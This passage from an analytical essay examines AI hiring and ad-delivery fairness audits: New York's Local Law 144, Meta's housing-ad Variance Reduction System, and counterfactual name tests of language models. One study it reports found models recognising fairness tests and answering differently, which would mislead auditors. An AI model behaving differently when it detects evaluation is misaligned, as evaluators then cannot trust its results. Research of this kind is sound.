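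An employer that lacks enough real data may use test data, and about one report in six did. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, and random scores will show little or no bias whatever the software does.

Missing data on race and sex are a more common problem. They affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. An auditor can work out how much this might matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants belong to unknown groups, then the group's true selection rate must lie between

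s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The city's résumé example leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were women the tool rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. The audit includes only 41 Native American applicants, and their ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. A ratio of 0.90 with half of the applicants missing is much less reliable than the same ratio with nobody missing, but the law treats the two alike.

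Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted a fifth of all ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. A ratio based on five people would mean very little, but without these ratios the law gives some of the most marginalised applicants no information about how their group fares.

Some auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One marked its audits as "passed" even where it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit that the auditor had marked as failed.

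### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. She added that it had not received many complaints, but the low number is weak evidence of compliance because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

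In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

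The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, put its procedures in writing and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI conducts these audits, so it has an interest in employers taking them seriously. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the Comptroller's "significant enforcement gaps" in a bulletin for employers. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, which may produce better evidence but doesn't require any employer to publish more.

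Local Law 144 has changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that others had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It's hard to know whether this reduced discrimination, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

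### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The case against Meta concerned housing advertisements. In June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when they chose which Facebook users saw these advertisements, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement on 27 June. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum, and stopped using an advertising tool called Special Ad Audience for housing. It also agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System, which handles each housing advertisement as follows:

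1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It counts all the advertisements these people saw and calculates each group's share of the total. These shares are the target.
2. Once the housing advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the times it has appeared. The people who have seen it are the actual audience.
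3. Meta measures the distance between the two sets of shares, which the settlement calls variance.
4. Software then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in the auctions that determine which advertisement a person sees, so that the actual shares move towards the target.
5. Every four months, Meta reports its coverage, which is the percentage of housing advertisements that ended up within 10 points of the target and the percentage that ended up within 5.

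The distance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose Black users account for 15% of the eligible total, Hispanic users for 20%, white users for 55% and everyone else for 10%. If their shares of one advertisement's appearances are 8%, 17%, 66% and 9%, the differences are 7, 3, 11 and 1 points. Half of their sum is 11, so the advertisement exceeds the 10-point limit. Meta would have to shift 11% of the appearances from white users to the other groups to match the eligible shares exactly.

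Meta uses the sex people state on their profiles and estimates race from surnames and addresses. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

The limits still allow large differences in exposure. If men and women each account for half of the eligible total, the 10-point limit allows an advertisement to appear 60% of the time to men and 40% to women. Women's exposure is then 0.67 of men's, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The gap can be much wider for a small group. If Black users account for 12% of the eligible total, their share of an advertisement could fall to 2% without breaking the 10-point limit, which would make their exposure ratio 0.15 compared with everyone else. The 5-point limit would allow a ratio of 0.55.

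### What Guidehouse verified

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as an independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. The figures below come from two Guidehouse reports, the March 2024 edition of *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* and the one issued that October.

| Advertisements within the limit | Required | Achieved, Sept–Dec 2023 | Achieved, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
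| **At least 300 appearances** | | | |
| Sex, 10 points | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5 points | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 appearances** | | | |
| Sex, 10 points | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 points | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
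| Estimated race, 5 points | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

In the first column, the 80.1% for estimated race is the minimum Meta had agreed to reach, not a measurement from before the system was in use. Meta reached 81.3% in late 2023, exceeding that minimum by 1.2 points. This difference doesn't measure how much the system improved delivery, because the table has no figures for advertisements without the system.

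Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. However, Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied, so it could catch arithmetic mistakes but would struggle to catch errors in the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested parts of the process on artificial data, and its questions about those tests led Meta to discover a fault that had made some samples of eligible users too small in late 2023. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could have inflated coverage by less than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

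### What the settlement counts

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, examined the settlement and then tested the system from outside. They object first that the settlement counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, instead of people. If Meta showed an ad for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would have half of the impressions. The distance from a target of 50% each would be zero, although the ad had reached 100 men and only one woman.

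The target has the same flaw. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but the men use Facebook more and see twice as many advertisements. The target for men is then 67% of impressions, so a two-to-one split in their favour would count as perfect.

Coverage also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the 81% target for race lets Meta exceed the 10-point limit on the other 19%. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using about 33,000 political advertisements that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024. If Meta exempted the largest 19% from the limit, 79% of all impressions would be exempt, compared with 19% if it chose the advertisements at random.

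This calculation shows what the terms allow, but it isn't evidence that Meta neglected large advertisements. Guidehouse's figures show slightly better coverage for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that also includes smaller ones. But the figures can't rule out neglect of the very largest, because an advertisement with 1,001 impressions counts as much as one with a million.

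Finally, the terms permit levelling down. Meta can close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people outside that group.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues compared 36 pairs of advertisements, each pair being the same advertisement run with and without the system. Half the pairs measured race and half measured sex. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing advertisements and may reject undeclared ones, so the researchers couldn't run a real housing advertisement without the system. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead, and declared one copy of each as housing to switch the system on. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and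 women.

The system met the settlement's requirements. In the race tests, all 18 advertisements were more than 10 points from the target without the system. With it, all 18 were within 10 points and 15 were within 5. Sex required less correction because 15 of 18 advertisements were already within 5 points without the system.

These distances depend on a target that Imana and colleagues had to estimate, because Meta doesn't publish it. They averaged the results of the advertisements run with the system on, which tends to make those advertisements look accurate. But their estimate of 42% Black users is close to the 43% among people on the voter lists whom Meta could match to accounts, so it's probably about right.

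Alongside this improvement, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These figures largely measure the same effect, since both copies had the same budget. Meta changes the bids on advertisers' behalf and doesn't report the changes, so a landlord wouldn't know why the same money now reached fewer tenants.

The hair product advertisement shows how levelling down can happen. The researchers expected it to go mostly to Black users and women without the system. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the number of people who saw it in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers and the other didn't gain a similar number. Six comparisons of one cheap advertisement are a small sample, and the two copies ran to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed.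 Still, reach fell on average across all 36 pairs.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which have no legally binding targets. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as housing, Black users received 43–44% of its impressions. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55–60%, not much below the 60–65% without the system. The test covered only one advertisement, but it suggests that the voluntary version is much weaker. This difference matters because the Dutch and French decisions against Meta were about job advertisements.

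Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Meta could therefore probably reduce the gap without losing as much reach. But splitting the budget means sorting people by race and sex before deciding what to show them, which invites a disparate treatment claim. Meta's system is somewhat easier to defend because the software that adjusts the bids isn't given anyone's race or sex.

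### The end of court oversight

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the judge approved it. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or report on them, and can change the system or switch it off. A Justice Department request for an extension would have been awkward to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII earlier that month, because Meta's system adjusts bids until the racial shares of an ad's audience approach a numerical target. The Fair Housing Act applies to Meta either way, so tenants can still sue over who sees its housing ads.

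### What a better rule would measure

Meta's metric changed who saw advertisements, while New York's mainly changed what a few dozen organisations posted on their websites. One reason is that Meta's settlement bound one company, covered all its housing advertisements and required a result, whereas New York had to regulate thousands of employers and let each one work out whether the law applied. The comparison isn't entirely fair to New York, since one company is much easier to supervise than a whole city's employers.

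| | Local Law 144 | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Result required | None | An agreed share of advertisements within 5 and 10 points of the target |
| Main effect | Some published audits, and some employers avoiding the tools | Racial shares closer to the target, but fewer people reached |
| How a company could game it | Claim that the tool isn't covered, rely on pooled data, or withhold a bad audit | Show advertisements repeatedly to the same people, neglect the largest ones, or reduce reach |
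| What to measure instead | Each employer's own ratios at its real cut-offs, with a range for missing data | People reached in each group, with separate targets for large and small advertisements and no fall in total reach |

Two proposals would change New York's law without requiring a new metric. Wright and colleagues would make the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, which would remove the easiest way to avoid the law. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file each audit with the city before using the tool, and would have the city publish all the audits in one place. Employers could then no longer hide a bad result by taking down a web page, and the city could look for employers that had filed nothing.

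For Meta, Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached and checking whether the advertisements that miss the limits are unusually large. They also suggest that Meta could share the cost of the adjustments instead of passing it all to advertisers. A reviewer could buy test advertisements, as they did, for a check that doesn't rely on Meta's totals.

It is harder to say whether New York should also set a minimum ratio for passing. Wright and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary minimum would be an improvement, because employers now take more legal risk by publishing a bad result than by hiding it. But with 23 ratios in an audit, a fair tool would often fail one by chance. The quickest way to pass would be to adjust scores by race or sex, which federal law forbids.

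A rule closer to discrimination law would treat a low ratio as a reason to ask the employer for more evidence if the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The employer would then have to justify its ranking and show that it had looked for a less discriminatory one. Under this rule, the employer with 200 applicants would have to publish its ratio of 0.50 for the top 20, but it wouldn't have to justify the ranking until further rounds of hiring showed that the gap was reliable.

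## Checking for harms that group metrics miss

Suppose the employer with 200 applicants retrains its software, and the next top 20 contains 12 men and 8 women. Each group's selection rate is 10%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The software might still have ranked every Black woman near the bottom, or marked one applicant down because of her name. The employer has to check for such harms separately, and each available check can also miss some harms.

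### Combinations of characteristics

Say that a tool ranks 100 people from each of four groups and selects 20 Black men, 20 white women and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Women | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The impact ratios for sex and for race are both 1.00, although the tool has rejected every Black woman and every white man. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, with rates of 100% and 0%. Such gaps can arise without anyone intending them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises experiments in which methods that equalise results for each characteristic separately often leave large gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white women.

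US courts were slow to recognise claims about combined groups. In 1976 a federal judge in Missouri refused to let five Black women combine race and sex in a case against General Motors. They alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, so later layoffs by seniority hit Black women hardest. The judge answered that General Motors had hired women, though they were white, and that Title VII created no special class of Black women. In *Jefferies v. Harris County* (1980), an appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. Since 2025, California's civil rights statutes have expressly covered discrimination based on combinations of characteristics.

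EU law offers less protection against discrimination on combined grounds. David Parris, an Irish lecturer, could not get a survivor's pension for his partner because the scheme required couples to marry or enter a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after he had passed that age. In 2016 the Court of Justice found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a claim that neither supported alone. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other characteristics, but only for pay. Britain's Equality Act has a section on discrimination based on two combined characteristics, but no government has brought it into force.

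One check is to compute a ratio for each combined group, as New York requires for sex and race, but Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that many such groups are too small for reliable rates. For example, six yes-or-no characteristics define 64 combined groups, so 200 applicants would leave an average of about three people in each. If the software selected 10% of applicants at random, a group of three would have nobody selected 73% of the time.

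Kearns and colleagues instead use software to search for the combined group with the worst gap, after multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. They prove that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst group every time, but ordinary machine learning methods worked well on crime data with 18 protected attributes. The weighting prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but it also discounts real gaps in small groups, which Title VII does not do. If the overall selection rate is 10% and the ranking system rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the weighted gap is 0.001. A group that makes up half of the applicants would have the same weighted gap if its selection rate were only 0.2 percentage points below the overall rate.

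The search also needs limits, because some description will always fit the people whom a model misjudges. It is probably best to choose a few combinations of traits in advance, based on past complaints or the history of the trade, and pool data from several hiring rounds. Some combinations will turn out not to matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six language models play job seekers of different races and sexes responding to advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black women and Black men had the lowest scores, which were almost identical at 6.80 and 6.78 out of 10.

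### Equality by making people worse off

Equal opportunity requires a system to find the same share of qualified people in each group, whether that share is 90% or 10%. A developer can therefore satisfy it by making the system worse for the group that was doing better. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down and illustrate it with cancer screening.

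To illustrate their example with invented numbers, suppose software flags 80% of the white patients who will develop lung cancer but only 60% of the Black patients who will. The hospital sets the software to flag more borderline Black patients, which raises their rate to 70%, but going further would produce too many false alarms. The hospital could then equalise the rates at 70% by no longer flagging some borderline white patients. The software would miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

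Developers can produce this outcome without choosing it. They usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness condition, and reversing the least certain predictions in both groups meets it with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits on standard income and credit data. In both cases, the gap closed partly because the group that was behind did better and partly because the other group did worse. Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

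A fixed number of places on a list gives some protection against levelling down, because any place a man loses goes to somebody else, but the quality of the list can still fall. In the earlier example, the top 20 included 12 of the 40 qualified men and four of the 20 qualified women, so the true positive rates were 30% and 20%. If the employer replaced four of the qualified men with four unqualified men, both rates would be 20% and equal opportunity would hold, but no woman would gain a place and the shortlist would be worse. Pass marks, loans and advertisements have no fixed number of places, so levelling down is easier there, as the tests of Meta's system suggested.

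Although discrimination law is meant to open opportunities, it sometimes allows institutions to close them to everyone. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city shut them, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). EU law restricts equalising by removing a benefit more for past periods than for future ones. The British company Avdel had let women retire on a full pension at 60 and men at 65, and it equalised the ages by raising women's to 65. In 1994 the Court of Justice allowed this for service after the change, but required the company to give men the women's terms for a period before it.

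Some philosophers think that equality is valuable even when it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote the claim, from one paper on fair machine learning, that there is "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. That may be true, but it is a reason to reduce errors for the group that has more of them. A better reply is that sharing a burden can lead to reform, since white patients who faced the same missed diagnoses might demand better software. The hospital would need some evidence of this before letting more cancers go undetected.

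The toolkit results are also less damning than the cancer example. A bank with a fixed amount to lend can't approve more women without approving fewer men, so men's approval rate may have had to fall for women's to rise. The objection applies only to losses that help nobody, and the toolkit results don't show how large those were.

An auditor can check for these harms by reporting each group's rates before and after a change, as well as the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues would go further and replace equality with a minimum for every group, such as finding at least 70% of future cancers. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the number of available places limits how high it can be. With 20 interviews for 200 applicants, men and women can't both have a selection rate above 10%.

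### Individual wrongs that cancel out

Software could lower some Black applicants' scores because of their race, raise others, and produce no gap on average. Title VII protects each individual, so the applicants whose scores were lowered would still have been wronged. A counterfactual audit checks for this by changing one detail of an application, usually the name, and running the software again.

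Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The two applications in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted the white-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

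Most of the individual changes cancel out in the averages. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names the most, by 3.01 points, but it treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs. These figures imply that it accepted only the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 pairs and only the white-named applicant in about 1,460. So although Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names on average, it accepted only the white-named applicant in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo, which did so in 953.

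It's unclear how many of these rejections had to do with race. Every pair in this comparison had one Black name and one white name, so some decisions might have changed just as easily between two white names. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for résumé scoring, gives some reason to suspect this. Llama 3.3 70B scored résumés edited to suggest an Asian or Black applicant about 0.35 points below the originals, but it also gave lower scores to the versions edited for every other racial group, so part of the drop may have come from the editing.

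*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants four at a time. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. For job rankings, the results ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place. Being listed first in the prompt raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 of a place, as large as any demographic effect in the study.

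The models also seemed to detect obvious tests. When four candidates differed only in name, every model ranked them as tied, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a hidden bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix in candidates of different quality to get informative rankings, so an employer that tests its software only with résumés that differ only in name may learn very little.

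Chance can also look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared scores for six combinations of race and sex. The spread between the highest and lowest groups was about 2.4 times the random difference between two runs, which they at first took for a substantial bias. But the spread of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance explained nearly all of it. After correcting for this, they found only a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

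### An audit with nine identities

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues audited rankings rather than single decisions in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote résumés without identity details, then rewrote each one for nine identities that combined sex, age, origin, distance from work, languages and disability. A matching model ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs.

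The team reports impact ratios of 0.84 to 0.92 for the nine identities, all above four-fifths. But each ratio is the share of the original top ten who stayed there, not a ratio of selection rates. A ratio of 0.84 means that 42 of 50 stayed. The software ranked candidates only against others with the same new identity, so ten of them always reached the top ten. If it had deducted 20 points from every disabled candidate, the order would not have changed and the ratio would have been 1.00. Such a penalty would have lowered the average scores, which instead rose very slightly for all nine identities.

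The rank stability results were less reassuring. Candidates moved 4.3 to 5.3 places on average, depending on the identity added, and one identity, an older woman with a disability, exceeded the team's warning threshold of five. That identity also had the largest rise in average score, so the movement isn't evidence of a penalty. The team didn't test neutral résumés that were reworded without adding an identity, so it's unclear how much of the movement came from the rewording. Still, a candidate who falls from ninth to thirteenth because of an irrelevant line on a résumé loses an interview, even if the average score for that identity rises.

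### What a name signals

The main objection to name-based audits is that changing a name changes more than perceived race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can mix ancestry and class with other cultural cues. Morla and colleagues found that, for the names they used, perceived social class closely followed perceived race. A lower score for a Black-sounding name might therefore reflect class or the name's unfamiliarity.

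This weakens a claim of disparate treatment but helps the employer less against a claim of disparate impact. A name has nothing to do with packing boxes, so a penalty that falls mostly on Black applicants' names would be hard to justify whichever association caused it.

Changing only the names can also miss discrimination, because software that ignores names may pick up race from something else. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could infer identity from the prose of résumés without names, and other research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. An auditor can also vary clubs, colleges or wording, but these cues can suggest things other than race. Leading a society for Black engineers, for instance, also suggests leadership.

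Counterfactual tests can also help reviewers find real applicants whose applications they should reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and features closely tied to them, with those of the favoured group, then scores the application again. The method was tested on US census data, with high income standing in for getting a job. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that it ranked highest found 55% of the people whom those features had harmed, while choosing decisions by group membership found 6%. But Barach counts someone as harmed if the same substitution reverses the decision, so the test has no independent record of who was wronged. The method also misses bias in anything the auditor has labelled as merit. If the retailer treats unbroken employment as merit, the method will not detect the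 penalty for gaps.

Correcting a gap between groups can harm a few individuals more than others. In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) give an example with four men and four women in which the smallest change that satisfies a gender rule moves one man down two places, another down one, and leaves the other two men where they were. Drawing at random from several rankings that satisfy the rule would instead lower each man by 0.75 of a place on average. This spreads the drops fairly among the men, but re-ranking by sex still carries legal risk.

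### Disability

Disability law sometimes requires an employer to treat one applicant differently from the rest. US, EU and British law all require reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants unless the burden on the employer would be too great. An employer doesn't meet that duty just because disabled applicants as a whole pass a test as often as everyone else. The test could still breach it by shutting out every blind applicant.

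Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied for a trainee post at Britain's Government Legal Service. The first stage was a multiple-choice test of judgement that a computer could mark. She asked to write short answers instead, but the Service told her no other format was available. She scored 12 out of 22, two marks below the pass mark. In 2017 an appeal tribunal upheld her claim, including the finding that the Service should have adjusted the test, without needing to know how disabled applicants had done on average.

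Counterfactual audits don't help much here either. Six of the nine identities in the ManpowerGroup team's audit included a disability, but the audit tested only how the software reacted to a phrase in a résumé. It couldn't show whether a disabled person would be able to finish the application.

A more useful check is a log of adjustment requests, which records what each applicant asked for, how long the employer took to answer, and whether the applicant could then complete the test. The log leaves out people who don't ask, and asking requires an applicant to know what the software measures and tell a stranger about a disability before getting the job. An empty log might mean that the test is accessible or that nobody dared to complain, so the employer also needs a named person who can offer another format without a long argument.

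### The same rejection at many employers

An employer's audit covers only its own applicants. Suppose ten employers each interview 10% of the same pool. If their choices are independent, about 35% of applicants will get no interview. If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, 90% will get none, and the other 10% will get ten interviews each. Every employer could have an impact ratio of 1.00 in both cases.

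Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary hiring rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts the same people out of much of the job market. Discrimination law isn't well suited to this problem because it applies to each employer separately, and because people whom software rejects everywhere for an odd turn of phrase usually don't belong to a legally protected group.

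In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share that would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. In the example, this measure is 90% divided by 35%, or about 2.6.

But real decisions are never quite independent. If they were, someone who made 100 applications at the Workday case's rate of about one offer for every 13 would have only a 1 in 3,000 chance of receiving no offers. The same person sends much the same résumé each time, however, and recruiters tend to agree about what a good one looks like, so long runs of rejection happened before anyone used software. To isolate the software's effect, an auditor would need to compare similarly qualified people, or compare employers that share a tool with employers that don't.

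Usually only the software company has records from enough employers to run this check. It could also reduce the problem by giving its customers different but equally accurate models, so that an applicant whom one model ranks too low would have a better chance at the next employer.

### When merit is distributed differently

Group metrics can also mislead when the groups have different mixes of strong and weak candidates, even if both groups are equally good on average. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gives each applicant's chance of doing the job well, and an employer interviews everyone whose chance is at least 60%.

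| Chance of doing the job well | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 |
| 20% | 50 | 20 |

Half of the men and half of the women would do the job well. The employer interviews 50% of the men and 20% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.40. It interviews 80% of the men who would do the job well, but only 32% of the women who would, so the process also falls far short of equal opportunity. The score is accurate, though, and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone.

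A biased rule can also look fair. In another pool, an employer selects half of the applicants from each group:

| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 men | 50 with a 90% chance, 50 with a 60% chance | 100 with a 20% chance |
| 200 women | 100 with a 75% chance | 100 with a 65% chance |

The selection rates are equal, and 75% of those selected in each group will do well, so demographic parity and predictive parity both hold. But the employer has rejected women with a 65% chance of doing well and accepted men with a 60% chance. Equal opportunity is violated, with true positive rates of 79% for men and 54% for women. However, the gap was even larger in the first example, where the employer held everyone to the same standard.

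In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, first published in 2018, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues point out that a metric averages over whole groups, while a decision rule makes a difference to the people near the cut-off. They also show that calibration can hide discrimination. A lender that scored people only by neighbourhood and ignored their incomes and payment records could have calibrated scores while turning away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

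Their argument is strongest on whether an employer holds women to a higher standard, which is a question about disparate treatment. It doesn't settle whether there is disparate impact. The first employer would still have to justify its cut-off, and it should ask why so many women have scores of 50%. If the software simply has less information about women, it will tend to give them scores near the middle. Collecting better information could then be a less discriminatory alternative.

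The natural check is to compare the weakest people selected from each group. In the second example, the weakest men had a 60% chance and the weakest women had a 75% chance, so women were held to a higher standard. In the first example, both had an 80% chance. With a ranked list, an auditor could compare how the last few men and women above the cut-off performed. There will often be too few of them to draw a conclusion, and biased performance ratings would distort this comparison as they do others.

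### What better measurement leaves to people

Better metrics could detect many of these harms. Auditors with enough data can compare the larger combined groups, report who lost out when a gap closed, and check the standard at the cut-off. They can also measure repeated rejection if somebody collects records across employers. For the other harms, the person affected needs an explanation or an adjustment, and someone with the authority to act.

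In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had used an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract that cost €10 a month. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the Court of Justice ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, detailed enough to contest it. A job applicant with such an explanation could tell a reviewer that the software had misread a job title or that she had spent a two-year gap caring for a parent. An audit of averages wouldn't reveal either fact. The right covers automated decisions, so an employer may dispute that it applies when a recruiter makes the final choice.

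People also have to decide what to measure. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people without AI training assessed a credit-rating model. They wanted to check features well beyond the legally protected ones, chose different metrics for different features, and often set stricter limits than the 80% ratio or 10-point gap that experts commonly use. A small study of one lending example can't determine what the law should require, and some of the participants' wishes would conflict with one another. But the study gives companies a reason to ask the people they rank before choosing a metric, because a specialist's default settings are also a choice about what counts as fair.
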